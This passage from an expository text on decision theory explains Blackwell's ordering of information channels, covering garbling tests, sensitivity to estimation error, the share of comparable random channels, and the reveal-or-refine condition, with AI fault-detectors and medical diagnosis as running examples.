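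$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.325&0.675\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.30\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

In his proof, Weber multiplies by an inverse matrix on the wrong side. He then proposes a ranking based on likelihood ratios (how many times more likely each answer is in one state than in the other), which he presents as weaker than Blackwell's. For channels with two states and two answers, the two rankings are the same.

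With more than two answers, comparing the extreme posteriors is not enough. The AI that can answer "faulty", "unsure" or "sound" has posteriors 6/7, 1/2 and 1/7, and its highest and lowest are more extreme than the 80% AI's 0.8 and 0.2. Yet an inspector who only wants to be right does better with the 80% AI, being right 80% of the time instead of 75%.

The integrated-distribution test handles any number of answers, as long as there are two states. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, calculate

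$$F(t)=\sum_{x\le t}p(x)\,(t-x),$$

where x runs over the channel's posteriors and p(x) is the probability of each. This equals the area under the cumulative distribution of the posteriors from 0 to t. P dominates Q exactly when F is at least as large for P as for Q at every threshold.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) explains why this works. It shows that with two states, the best payoff in any decision problem is a sum of best payoffs from problems with at most two actions. After rescaling, each of these problems that matters for comparing P and Q is that of an inspector who ships a part when the probability of a fault is below t and scraps it otherwise. F(t) is her expected gain over scrapping everything. So if P is at least as good as Q for inspectors with every possible threshold, it is at least as good for everyone.

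Börgers proves that you only need to check the thresholds equal to P's own posteriors, though QuantEcon runs a version of this check at 200 thresholds. P's graph is straight between those posteriors, Q's graph never bends downwards, and the two graphs meet at 0 and at 1. So if P's graph is at least as high as Q's at each of P's posteriors, it is at least as high everywhere.

To check whether the 90% AI dominates the three-answer AI, you therefore need only t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. At 0.1, F is zero for both. At 0.9, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the 90% AI. For the three-answer AI it is

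$$0.35\left(0.9-\tfrac17\right)+0.3\,(0.9-0.5)+0.35\left(0.9-\tfrac67\right)=0.4.$$

The 90% AI passes both checks, so it dominates.

At t = 0.5, F is 0.15 for the 80% AI and 0.125 for the three-answer AI, so the 80% AI is not a garbling of the three-answer AI. At t = 0.2, F is 0 for the 80% AI and 0.02 for the three-answer AI, so the three-answer AI is not a garbling of the 80% AI either. The two are therefore incomparable, and which is better depends on the inspector. An inspector who only wants to be right has a threshold of 0.5 and does better with the 80% AI. An inspector for whom shipping a faulty part is four times as bad as scrapping a sound one has a threshold of 0.2 and does better with the three-answer AI.

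### Calculating with more states

With two states and more than two answers, the parallelogram becomes a polygon with more sides. According to *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018), one channel is then a garbling of another exactly when its polygon lies inside the other's. With three or more states, the polygon becomes a solid called a zonotope. Bertschinger and Rauh show that containment then guarantees an advantage only to recipients who choose between two actions, so it is necessary for dominance but not always sufficient.

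There is a simpler method when P has as many answers as states and its table is invertible. The only table that can satisfy Q = PG is G = P⁻¹Q. Its rows sum to 1 because the rows of P and Q do, so Q is a garbling of P exactly when G has no negative entries.

Suppose a part may be sound, cracked or rusted, and an AI names its condition correctly 80% of the time, with each wrong answer having probability 0.1. Then

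$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{-1}=\frac17\begin{pmatrix}9&-1&-1\\-1&9&-1\\-1&-1&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

A program that reports "fault" whenever this AI answers "cracked" or "rusted" will report it with probability 0.2 for sound parts and 0.9 for cracked or rusted ones. Multiplying P⁻¹ by the column (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) gives (0, 1, 1), which is the rule the program follows.

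Now suppose a separately trained yes/no model has the same false alarm rate as the program and catches 90% of cracks but only 60% of rust. This model is not a garbling of the three-answer AI, even though it looks strictly worse than the program. P⁻¹ times (0.2, 0.9, 0.6) is about (0.04, 1.04, 0.61). The second entry is above 1, so the matching entry in the "no fault" column is about −0.04, which cannot be a probability.

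This is because the yes/no model's poor record on rust makes its "fault" answer better evidence of a crack. For example, a mechanic might gain 9 by repairing a cracked part and lose 1 by sending any other part for crack repair, with all three conditions equally likely. With no AI, she repairs everything and expects (9 − 1 − 1)/3 = 7/3. The three-answer AI is worth nothing to her, because even after "rusted" or "sound" she does at least as well by repairing the part. If she repairs only the parts that the yes/no model flags, she expects (0.9 × 9 − 0.2 − 0.6)/3 = 7.3/3, so that model is worth 0.1 to her. If the yes/no model caught only 80% of cracks, all the entries of G would be positive and the three-answer AI would dominate it.

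*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) states this test in terms of beliefs. When P has as many answers as states and its table is invertible, P dominates Q exactly when every posterior from Q is a weighted average of posteriors from P. Without those assumptions, the condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient, as the example of the three-answer AI and the 80% AI showed. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that the condition is much easier to check than a garbling, since you can plot the posteriors and see whether it holds.

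For tables of any size, you can search for G directly with a linear program, which is a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The conditions are

$$G(t\mid s)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_t G(t\mid s)=1,\qquad \sum_s P(s\mid\theta)\,G(t\mid s)=Q(t\mid\theta).$$

With 5 states, 20 answers from P and 10 from Q, there are 200 unknowns, which is a small problem for a computer. If there is no solution, the solver can return payoffs that prove it. These are the numbers v(t,θ) from the proof of Blackwell's theorem, and a recipient with these payoffs strictly prefers Q.

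QuantEcon uses a closely related method. Its code searches for the G that makes PG closest to Q, and accepts Q as a garbling if the remaining distance is below one millionth. The distance is about five billionths when the code reconstructs the 75% channel from the three-answer channel, and 0.14 in the opposite direction.

### Small errors in the tables

A table estimated from data has small errors, and even a tiny error can change the result of an exact test. An extreme example comes from the end of Blackwell's 1951 paper. Suppose an AI recommends replacing a part with probability 0 if it is new, 0.5 if it is worn and 1 if it is broken. In any garbling of this channel, the probability of each answer for worn parts must be exactly halfway between the probabilities for new and broken parts. A second AI that recommends replacement with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 is almost useless, but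 it isn't a garbling of the first because the halfway point is 0.505, not 0.50.

Only an unusual recipient would prefer the almost useless AI. Suppose all three conditions are equally likely, and someone gains 1 by acting on a new or broken part and loses 2 by acting on a worn one. The more decisive AI never helps this person, because acting has an expected payoff of zero after either answer. Acting only when the almost useless AI recommends replacement has an expected payoff of (0.49 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003.

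The problem also appears when comparing a batch of worn parts with a batch that is half new and half broken. The decisive AI recommends replacing half of each batch, so its overall answers do not distinguish them. The other AI recommends replacing 50% of one batch and 50.5% of the other. For P to dominate Q, any two mixtures of states that produce the same answer frequencies under P must also do so under Q. Rosenthal (2025) proves in *Prior-Free Blackwell* that this condition, stated in terms of the two tables' null spaces, is weaker than Blackwell's. Whenever there are more states than answers, some different mixtures produce the same frequencies under P, so dominance requires exact equalities that estimated tables will almost never satisfy.

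Having enough answers removes that problem, but sampling error can still make the test reject a true garbling. The program that extracts "fault" from the three-answer AI is a garbling by construction. Suppose a tester doesn't know this and estimates the program's table from a separate sample of 1,000 parts in each condition, which would typically give an error of one percentage point. If the rate for cracked parts comes out as 0.91 instead of 0.90, an entry of G rises from 1 to about 1.01 and the test wrongly rejects the garbling. Rules that only extract or delete are especially vulnerable, because every entry of G is already 0 or 1.

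Errors also grow when P is a weak channel. If one AI is right 51% of the time and another is right 50.5% of the time, a clerk can reproduce the weaker one by flipping a quarter of the stronger one's answers. If a tester measures the weaker AI's accuracy as 51.5%, the required flip probability becomes −1/4, which is impossible. A one-point error in the table has changed the flip probability in G by 50 points. Comparisons based on estimated tables therefore usually need a tolerance.

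### What you would need to know about a language model

To run these tests on a language model, you need the probability of each answer in every state. Asking the same question a thousand times shows only how the model answers in the true state, not how it would have answered if another state were true.

For factory parts, you can test the model on many faulty parts and many sound ones. For a single fact, such as whether a particular chemical is toxic, you would have to assemble a set of similar chemicals, some toxic and some not, and the table would depend on which ones you chose. You would also have to keep the model version, the sampling settings and the mix of question phrasings fixed. In the experiment with toxic comments, the researchers could create both states themselves by training two models and randomly assigning one to each test text.

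Long answers are also difficult because, if a model never writes the same page twice, each page in the data appears with only one state, and a simple count makes every page look like conclusive evidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* avoids this by grouping similar texts or images into clusters. It estimates the posterior for each cluster from one part of the data, and accepts a clustering only if decisions based on those posteriors do nearly as well on the rest.

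Clustering can break a garbling relation. An AI's prediction is a garbling of the full X-ray, but it may contain details that the X-ray's cluster has lost, so someone who has only the cluster could learn something from the prediction. The researchers therefore restrict their search to clusterings that keep the predictions and explanations as garblings of the clustered inputs.

Without that restriction, clustered tables can still support some conclusions if the estimates are accurate. Clustering garbles a channel, so if the clustered version of P dominates Q, then P does too. If P doesn't dominate the clustered version of Q, it doesn't dominate Q either. But if the clustered version of P doesn't dominate Q, P itself still may, because the clustering may have removed the information that made P dominate.

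## Why can most pairs of channels not be ranked?

### Channels with opposite strengths

The never-misses channel flags every faulty part and half of the sound ones. The no-false-alarms channel flags half of the faulty parts and none of the sound ones. Suppose a mechanic must decide whether to replace a part that is faulty with probability 1/2. Replacing it gains her 1 if it is faulty and loses her c if it is sound, while leaving it alone gains nothing. She should replace the part when the probability of a fault is above c/(1 + c).

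| | c = 3 | c = 1 | c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace if the probability of a fault is above | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of never misses | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Value of no false alarms | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

At c = 3, a flag from the never-misses channel raises the probability of a fault to only 2/3. That is too low to justify a replacement, so she leaves every part alone, as she would have without an AI. A flag from the no-false-alarms channel means the part is certainly faulty. This channel flags a quarter of all parts, and she gains 1 each time she replaces one.

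At c = 1/3 she would replace every part if she had no AI. The no-false-alarms channel doesn't change this, because after "sound" the probability of a fault is still 1/3. After "sound" from the never-misses channel, the part is certainly sound. This happens a quarter of the time and saves her 1/3, so the channel is worth 1/12. (If we tripled all her payoffs, it would be worth 1/4, the same as the other channel at c = 3.)

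Shannon's mutual information doesn't rank the two channels either. It is the average fall in entropy when the answer arrives. At even odds, the mechanic starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the never-misses channel answers "faulty", which happens three times in four, she has 0.92 bits left, and if it answers "sound", she has none. The channel therefore carries about 0.31 bits, and the same calculation gives 0.31 bits for the no-false-alarms channel.

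Neither of these two channels can dominate the other, because swapping the words "faulty" and "sound" everywhere in one table gives the other table. If one channel dominated, swapping the states in both tables would show that the other dominated it in return. The two would then be equally informative and would produce the same posteriors, which they don't.

The same thing happens with less extreme errors. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) compares a channel that transmits one state perfectly and the other with 10% noise to a channel with the two states swapped. For example, one AI might catch 90% of faulty parts and raise no false alarms, while another catches every faulty part and clears 90% of the sound ones. If half the parts are faulty, and a correct decision is worth 2 for a faulty part and 1 for a sound one, an inspector expects an average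 of 1.4 per part with the first AI and 1.45 with the second. If sound parts matter more, the first AI is better.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) gives a medical example. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. A Covid treatment gains 30 if the patient has Covid and loses 20 if they have flu. Treating everyone who coughs has an expected payoff of 8.5 per patient, while treating everyone without a fever has 6.5. For a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, fever is the better guide by the same margin.

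A developer deciding whether to tune an AI toward alarm or by the same amount toward reassurance is therefore choosing between channels that Blackwell's ordering cannot rank.

### Certainty blocks a ranking

Even a much more accurate AI may not dominate a less accurate one. The 90% channel carries 0.53 bits and the never-misses channel only 0.31, yet the 90% channel doesn't dominate. Only the never-misses channel can rule a fault out, and garbling the 90% channel's output can't create that certainty.

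Making an AI more accurate doesn't rank it above the never-misses channel unless its accuracy reaches certainty. Consider an AI that is right 99.9% of the time in both states, and an inspector who loses 2,000 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a sound one. After the answer "sound", the probability of a fault is 0.001, so shipping has an expected loss of 2. Scrapping loses at most 1, so she scraps every part, and the AI is worth nothing to her. The never-misses channel lets her safely ship the quarter of parts that it clears, which is worth 0.25 to her.

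Such an inspector is unusual, and one might reasonably leave her out when choosing an AI, but Blackwell's ordering doesn't allow this.

### Fewer answers than states

Now suppose there are three states instead of two, so a part can be new, worn or broken, and an AI says only "replace" or "keep". We can describe any such AI by its probability of saying "replace" in each state, and picture these three probabilities as a point in a cube.

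To garble an AI's answers, a clerk chooses two numbers: the probability of passing on "replace" when the AI answered "replace", and the probability of passing on "replace" when it answered "keep". Varying these numbers produces only a flat slice of the cube, and the slice has no volume. A second AI picked at random from the cube therefore has probability zero of being a garbled version of the first. The same is true with the two AIs swapped, so two random AIs of this kind are almost never comparable.

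Suppose there are N states, P has m possible answers and Q has k. A garbling table from P to Q has m(k − 1) free numbers, while Q has N(k − 1). When m is smaller than N, the garblings of P therefore have zero volume among the possible tables for Q. With ten states and yes/no answers, they form a two-dimensional slice of a ten-dimensional cube.

The channel from Blackwell's 1951 paper that recommends replacement with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 is an example. The channels it dominates form a slice, and a tiny change can move a channel off that slice. Blackwell took this as a sign that the ordering is very demanding when there are more than two states.

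Rankable pairs exist even though they have zero volume. If a program computes one answer from the other, the pair is rankable by construction. But two separately trained models that answer yes or no to a question with three or more relevant possibilities would be rankable only by coincidence.

This argument doesn't apply to a model that writes a page, because the model has far more possible answers than there are states. With enough answers, the garblings of a channel have positive volume, and we can ask how large it is.

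### How many pairs are comparable?

For N states and N answers, the simplest way to define a random channel is to treat all tables as equally likely. *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble* (Chafaï, 2007) studies this uniform distribution. The rows are independent. To draw each one, you take N independent exponential random variables and divide each by their sum. A table drawn this way is invertible with probability 1.

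Fix a table P and draw Q at random. Q is a garbling of P if Q = PG for some garbling table G. To specify G, you need only its first N − 1 columns, because the last column makes the rows sum to 1. Multiplying by P turns each column g into Pg, which scales N-dimensional volume by |det P|, the size of P's determinant. With N − 1 free columns, the total scaling is |det P| multiplied by itself N − 1 times. The tables G fill the whole space of N × N channels, so

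$$\Pr(Q\text{ is a garbling of }P)=|\det P|^{\,N-1}.$$

When N = 2, this is the area of the parallelogram from the proof of Blackwell's theorem. For the 90% channel, the area is 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8, so that channel dominates 80% of all yes/no channels about two states. The never-misses and no-false-alarms channels each dominate half of them.

With more states, the share falls quickly, even for a good AI. Suppose an AI names the correct state 90% of the time and divides its errors equally among the other states. The formula gives:

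| Number of states | Share of random channels that it dominates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.007% |

The last figure looks odd, because most random tables describe rather poor channels. Inverting the ten-state AI's table shows that the AI dominates Q exactly when every entry of Q is at least one ninth of its column's average. If an entry is much smaller than that, the corresponding answer nearly rules out some state, more firmly than the 90% AI ever can. Each entry of a random table falls below the threshold about one time in ten, and there are a hundred entries. So nearly every poor channel has an answer that is unusually good at ruling out some state, and someone with the right payoffs can use it.

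To find the share of comparable pairs, average the formula over P and double the result, since either channel may be the one that dominates. (They dominate each other with probability zero.)

$$\text{share of comparable pairs}=2\,\mathbb{E}\,|\det P|^{\,N-1}.$$

For N = 2, the determinant is f − s, where f is the probability of the answer "faulty" when the part is faulty and s is the probability of that answer when the part is sound. Since f and s are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the determinant averages 1/3. Either channel in a pair could be the more informative one, so the share of comparable pairs is twice that, or two thirds.

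For N = 3, we need the average of the squared determinant. Beck, Lv and Potechin (2025), in *Analysing the Moments of the Determinant of a Random Matrix*, give a formula due to Fortet for a matrix X with independent entries drawn from one distribution. If each entry has mean m₁ and mean square m₂,

$$\mathbb{E}(\det X)^2=N!\,\bigl(m_2+m_1^2(N-1)\bigr)\bigl(m_2-m_1^2\bigr)^{N-1}.$$

For exponential variables with mean 1, m₂ = 2, and the formula simplifies to (N + 1)!. Dividing each row of X by its sum gives P. The row sums are independent of P and have mean square N(N + 1), so

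$$\mathbb{E}(\det P)^2=\frac{(N+1)!}{\bigl(N(N+1)\bigr)^N}.$$

This is 1/72 for N = 3, so 1/36 of pairs are comparable. As an independent check, |det P| for three states is also the area of a triangle with random corners inside a triangle of area 1, and the reference site MathWorld gives 1/72 for the mean square of that area.

For N = 4, the exponent in the formula is 3. Since |det P| is at most 1, its cube is at most its square, which has mean 120/20⁴ = 0.00075. Fewer than 0.15% of pairs are therefore comparable. Beck and colleagues also give a formula for the fourth moment, which allows a tighter bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean cube is at most the square root of the product of the second and fourth moments, so the share is below 0.015%. For N = 5, the exponent is 4, so we can use the fourth moment directly and don't need a bound.

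| States and answers | Share of pairs that are comparable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/36, or about 2.8% |
| 4 | less than 0.015% |
| 5 | about 1 in 23 million |

Under the uniform distribution, most pairs of channels are incomparable in Blackwell's ordering when there are three or more states, but not in the smallest case. People commonly describe most pairs as incomparable. De Oliveira and colleagues, for example, expect that sources will often be unranked because the ordering is so demanding.

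The uniform distribution is only an illustration. Real AIs' tables are not drawn at random, and models trained on similar data may have similar patterns of error. The measurements on language-model forecasters discussed later are a better guide to practice.

Even for two states, though, 2/3 is probably too high for a developer choosing between serious rivals, since many random pairs are comparable only because one channel is much better than the other. If Q = PG, then |det Q| = |det P| × |det G|, and |det G| is less than 1 unless G only relabels the answers. Two channels with equal determinants are therefore either the same up to labels or incomparable. For a yes/no AI that is right more often than not, the determinant f − s is twice its accuracy on a balanced test, minus 1. So if two such AIs have the same accuracy on that test, they can't be ranked unless their tables are identical. If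 their accuracies are close, they can be ranked only if their tables are nearly the same.

### A difference that needs three states

Three states also allow a kind of disagreement that two states do not. In an example adapted from Bertschinger and Rauh, a part is sound, cracked or rusted, each with probability 1/3. One AI names the condition half the time and otherwise answers "don't know". Another never names the condition but always rules out one of the two wrong ones, chosen at random.

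Anyone who chooses between only two actions does at least as well with the AI that names conditions. But suppose a mechanic must apply one of three treatments, each of which gains 1 in two conditions and loses 5 in the third. With the AI that excludes a condition, she knows which treatment is safe and always gains 1. With the AI that names conditions, she gains 1 half the time and expects −1 when it answers "don't know", so her average gain is 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2 for this figure, apparently by mistake.) The excluding AI doesn't dominate either, since it never identifies the condition with certainty.

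### Changing the list of states

Whether two channels can be ranked also depends on how finely we describe the states. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can again call cracked, rusted and sound. Suppose 3/8 of parts are cracked, 3/8 are rusted and 1/4 are sound.

| | Chance of a flag if cracked | If rusted | If sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed AI | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
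| Crack-focused AI | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If we merge "cracked" and "rusted" into "faulty", the two AIs become identical. Each flags two thirds of faulty parts and no sound ones, so everyone who cares only about whether a part is faulty values them equally.

With all three states, the AIs are incomparable. Suppose a salvager gains 1 by treating a rusted part for rust or shipping a sound one, and gains nothing from a cracked part. She expects 1/2 with the even-handed AI and 3/8 with the crack-focused AI, but she could get 3/8 without any AI by treating every part for rust. If cracked parts were repairable and rusted parts were worthless, she would expect 1/2 with the even-handed AI and 5/8 with the crack-focused one.

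Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical because the only thing about a part that affects the even-handed AI's answers is whether it is faulty, and the crack-focused AI is just as good at telling that. They show that the even-handed AI can be better for some purposes even when the crack-focused AI is strictly better at telling faulty parts from sound ones. For example, if the even-handed AI flagged only 65% of faulty parts, it would be a garbling of the crack-focused AI on the merged states, but the salvager would still prefer it.

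The two comparisons cover different decision problems, which resolves the puzzle. A ranking on the merged states applies to people whose payoffs depend only on whether the part is faulty. The salvager's payoffs treat cracked and rusted parts differently, so her problem can't be written in terms of "faulty" and "sound", and the ranking doesn't apply to her.

The example shows that adding noise to an AI's input can help a recipient. If each faulty part were swapped for a randomly chosen faulty part before the crack-focused AI examined it, that AI would become the even-handed one, which is more useful to the salvager. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which only rules out gains from adding noise to the answers. No clerk who saw only the crack-focused AI's answers could reproduce those of the even-handed AI.

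Ranking the two AIs by Shannon information puts them in the wrong order for her. At these frequencies, the crack-focused AI carries 0.66 bits about the three conditions and the even-handed AI carries 0.31. Rauh and colleagues state that this kind of blurring lowers mutual information whatever the frequencies of the states, but their argument works only for the frequencies used to construct the blurred channel. If no parts were cracked, the even-handed AI would carry more information, because it catches twice as much rust.

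Merging states can create a ranking but can't destroy one, provided both channels are merged with the same frequencies. Merging averages the rows of each table, which is the same as multiplying P and Q on the left by some matrix L. If Q = PG, then LQ = (LP)G, so the same garbling G turns LP into LQ. Because splitting states reverses merging, it can destroy a ranking but not create one.

Merging conditions can create a ranking, as a pair from the previous section shows. The AI that names one of three conditions with 80% accuracy didn't dominate the yes/no model that caught 90% of cracks and 60% of rust. If cracks and rust are equally common and we merge them into one condition, the yes/no model catches 75% of faults with a 20% false alarm rate. The three-answer AI can catch 90% with the same false alarm rate, so it now dominates.

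But merging states makes the comparison depend on the prior, which Blackwell's ordering was supposed to avoid, because the rows of a merged table depend on how common each original state is. In the salvager's factory, the even-handed AI flags 2/3 of faulty parts however many of them are rusted. The crack-focused AI flags 5/6 of them if a quarter are rusted, and 1/2 if three quarters are. On the merged states, the crack-focused AI therefore dominates in the first case and is dominated in the second. The comparison is independent of the prior only once the list of states is fixed.

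For a ranking to cover every possible recipient, a developer who doesn't know the recipients has to keep every distinction that could matter to any of them. Each distinction adds states, which makes a ranking less likely. For example, one AI may dominate another at identifying toxic chemicals on a test set labelled "toxic" and "safe". That ranking covers people who need only that distinction, in a population with a similar mix of chemicals. It doesn't cover a doctor choosing an antidote, who also needs to know which kind of poison it is.

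### Is there a least channel above both?

If neither of two AIs dominates the other, a developer might look for a third that dominates both without being any better than necessary. With two states, such a channel always exists. Bertschinger and Rauh construct it by drawing both channels' polygons and taking the smallest convex shape that contains them. For the never-misses and no-false-alarms channels, this gives:

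| | "Faulty" | "Unsure" | "Sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part is faulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Part is sound | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This AI gives a certain answer half the time and an uninformative "unsure" the other half. Reading "unsure" as "faulty" turns it into the never-misses channel, and reading it as "sound" turns it into the no-false-alarms channel. Any channel that dominates both of those also dominates this one. The overlap of the two polygons gives the best channel that both channels dominate, an AI that is right two thirds of the time in each state.

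Suppose a doctor knows how cough and fever each relate to Covid and flu, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with two states, the best payoff she can guarantee equals her payoff from the least channel above both cough and fever. For example, suppose she can give a Covid treatment, a flu treatment, both or neither, and the payoffs add up. Either symptom alone gives her 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, but using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees her 8.5 + 8.5 = 17.

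With three or more states, two channels may have no least channel above both. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this with the following two tables, in which each row is a state:

$$K_1=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&2\\2&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&2&1\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For each of the three states, we can define a yes/no detector that answers "yes" with probability 5/6 in that state and 1/3 in the other two. Both K₁ and K₂ dominate all three detectors. For example, you can imitate the first state's detector by answering "yes" after K₁'s second answer, answering "no" after its third, and tossing a fair coin after its first. The chance of "yes" in the first state is then 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 = 5/6.

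A least channel above the three detectors would have to lie below both K₁ and K₂. To see why this is impossible, consider each channel's zonotope, the solid made up of every yes/no rule the channel allows. The least channel's solid would have to fit inside both K₁'s and K₂'s, and so inside their overlap. It would also have to contain the rules of all three detectors, those rules with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and the two constant rules. These eight points are all the corners of the overlap, so the solid would have to be the whole overlap.

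But the overlap has triangular faces. Every face of a zonotope looks the same after half a turn, and a triangle doesn't, so no channel has this solid. The three detectors therefore have no least channel above them. Some pair of channels must also lack one, because if every pair had one, you could combine the detectors two at a time and reach a least channel above all three.

For a doctor deciding among three or more diseases, there may then be no single channel that represents what she can safely get from two sources. De Oliveira and colleagues note that the worst correlation for her generally depends on the decision she faces.

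## Does the ranking hold for a recipient who has other information or asks many times?

So far, every recipient has had only a prior and one channel. Real recipients also have their own measurements, other people's opinions and perhaps a second AI. Whether Blackwell's ordering still holds for them depends mainly on how this other information relates to the AI's errors.

### Independent information

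Suppose an inspector taps each part with a hammer before she reads the AI's answer, and the ring correctly indicates the part's condition 70% of the time. Suppose also that the hammer test's errors are unrelated to the AI's errors, both among faulty parts and among sound parts, so the two sources are independent given the state.

Blackwell proved in 1951 that adding a source of this kind preserves dominance. If P dominates Q, then P with the hammer test dominates Q with the hammer test. The garbler leaves the hammer result alone and garbles P's answer as before. In each state, the garbled answer has Q's probabilities and is independent of the hammer result, as Q's own answer would be. The same argument works for any number of sources, so ten independent answers from P dominate ten independent answers from Q.

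Independence is a strong assumption when the second source is another AI. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combine several language models' answers by multiplying their probabilities, which is exact only if the models' private information is independent given the state. They warn that the result is overconfident when the models' training data overlap. For example, if two AIs that are each right 90% of the time both answer "faulty", the probability of a fault is 0.988 if their errors are independent, but 0.9 if they always make the same mistakes.

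### An answer that needs a key

Now suppose each part lies next to a reference part, which is equally likely to be faulty or sound, regardless of the inspected part's condition. A comparison AI always correctly reports whether the two parts are in the same condition. Its report encrypts the inspected part's condition, using the reference part's condition as a random one-bit key.

To someone who doesn't know the reference part's condition, the comparison AI is useless. It answers "same" half the time for faulty parts and half the time for sound ones, so the 90% AI dominates it. But someone who knows the reference part's condition can work out the other part's condition with certainty. For the inspector who only wants to be right, the values are:

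| | Value of the 90% AI | Value of the comparison AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the reference part's condition | 0.4 | 0 |
| She knows it | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Her knowledge of the reference part is also worthless by itself. Blackwell's result doesn't apply here because the key and the answer are not independent given the state. For a given condition of the part, either one determines the other.

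Even if a developer shows that an AI's answers alone carry no information about some fact, a reader who has the right key may still be able to work out that fact from the answers.

The ranking can also fail when the recipient already has one of the two sources. Suppose the aircraft inspector, who loses 5 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a sound one, already reads the 90% AI's answers. A second copy of them is worth nothing to him. But if the 80% AI's errors are independent of the 90% AI's, he can ship only the parts that both call "sound", which lowers his expected loss from 0.30 to 0.19. The weaker AI is therefore worth 0.11 to him as an addition, although the stronger one dominates it.

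### Reveal or refine

The two tables can't show whether a ranking holds in such cases, because they don't describe how the sources' answers occur together. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) include this information by representing each state as a line from 0 to 1, with a point on it picked at random. Each possible answer covers some stretch of each line. The lengths of the stretches give the source's table, and their positions determine how its answers are related to those of every other source.

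One answer refines another if it covers only points that the other also covers. Anyone who sees the first can then work out the second. For example, a page written by an AI refines the verdict that a program extracts from it.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, use this representation to find when one source is worth at least as much as another to every recipient, whatever other information she has. The condition, called reveal-or-refine, is that each answer from the better source either reveals the state or refines an answer from the other source.

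This is enough because, after any answer from the better source, the recipient knows either the state or what the other source would have answered. If she knows the state, nothing else could help her. In either case she can do at least as well as she could with the other source, whatever other information she has.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some answer s from P leaves at least two states possible and doesn't settle what Q answered. Then there are two situations in which P answers s, but which differ both in the state and in Q's answer. (Take a situation from each of two states. If Q answers the same in both, take a third situation in which Q answers differently. Its state must differ from at least one of the first two.)

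Suppose the recipient also has an informant who names the state except in these two situations, when he stays silent. If she has Q, its answer distinguishes the two situations, so she always knows the state. If she has P, she reads s in both and has to guess. She therefore prefers Q if she wants to identify the state.

Editing by a fixed rule that depends only on the answer passes this test, because the original refines the edited version. So no reader can prefer the edited version, whatever other information she has.

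Random noise doesn't pass this test. The clerk flips one in eight of the 90% AI's answers. If a supervisor checks the clerk's versions and tells the inspector only whether each one is right, an inspector who sees the clerk's version can work out the part's condition for certain. If she sees the original answer instead, she doesn't know whether the clerk flipped it, so she does best to follow the AI whatever the supervisor tells her, and is right 90% of the time. The noisier answer is better for her because the supervisor's report depends on the noise.

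Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if P's table dominates Q's, then for any source with Q's table, one can construct a source with P's table that refines it. But Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica prove in *Information Hierarchies* that for some larger collections of tables, no choice of sources with those tables makes every dominating source refine all the sources it dominates.

Reveal-or-refine is a strict condition because it covers all other information a recipient might have. If a developer knows what else the recipients have, a weaker condition is enough. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) describes a version that holds the other source fixed and requires the recipient to prefer P to Q after each of that source's possible results.

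### Answers that arrive in sequence

People often act on one answer before receiving the next, so the timing of the answers can matter as well as their content. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, extend reveal-or-refine to this case. One sequence of answers is at least as good as another, for every dynamic decision problem and whatever other information the recipient has, exactly when in every period it either reveals the state to her or lets her work out everything the other sequence would have shown her by then.

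The condition is necessary in each period because some recipients care only about the action they take in that period. It is sufficient because a recipient with the better sequence can imitate any plan based on the other sequence, at least until she learns the state. After that, she needs no more information.

Even when one answer Blackwell-dominates another, a recipient may prefer to see the less informative one first. An example that Whitmeyer and Williams adapt from a 1996 paper by Greenshtein can be set in a factory where four parts in five are sound. Shipping a faulty part loses 10 and scrapping a sound one loses 1. One AI is right 3/4 of the time and another 2/3 of the time, with independent errors. The inspector reads one answer today and can decide at once or pay 0.1 to wait for the other answer tomorrow.

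With these stakes, she ships only if both AIs answer "sound". If today's answer is "faulty", she scraps the part immediately, since tomorrow's answer couldn't change her decision. If today's answer is "sound", it is worth paying to wait for tomorrow's. The order doesn't change her final decision, but she has to wait 65% of the time if she reads the stronger AI first and only 60% if she reads the weaker one first, so she prefers to start with the weaker one.

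This can't happen when the stronger first answer passes the reveal-or-refine test. For example, if an inspector can read either the full page or only its extracted verdict today, and both will be available tomorrow, starting with the page is never worse.

### When advice replaces inquiry

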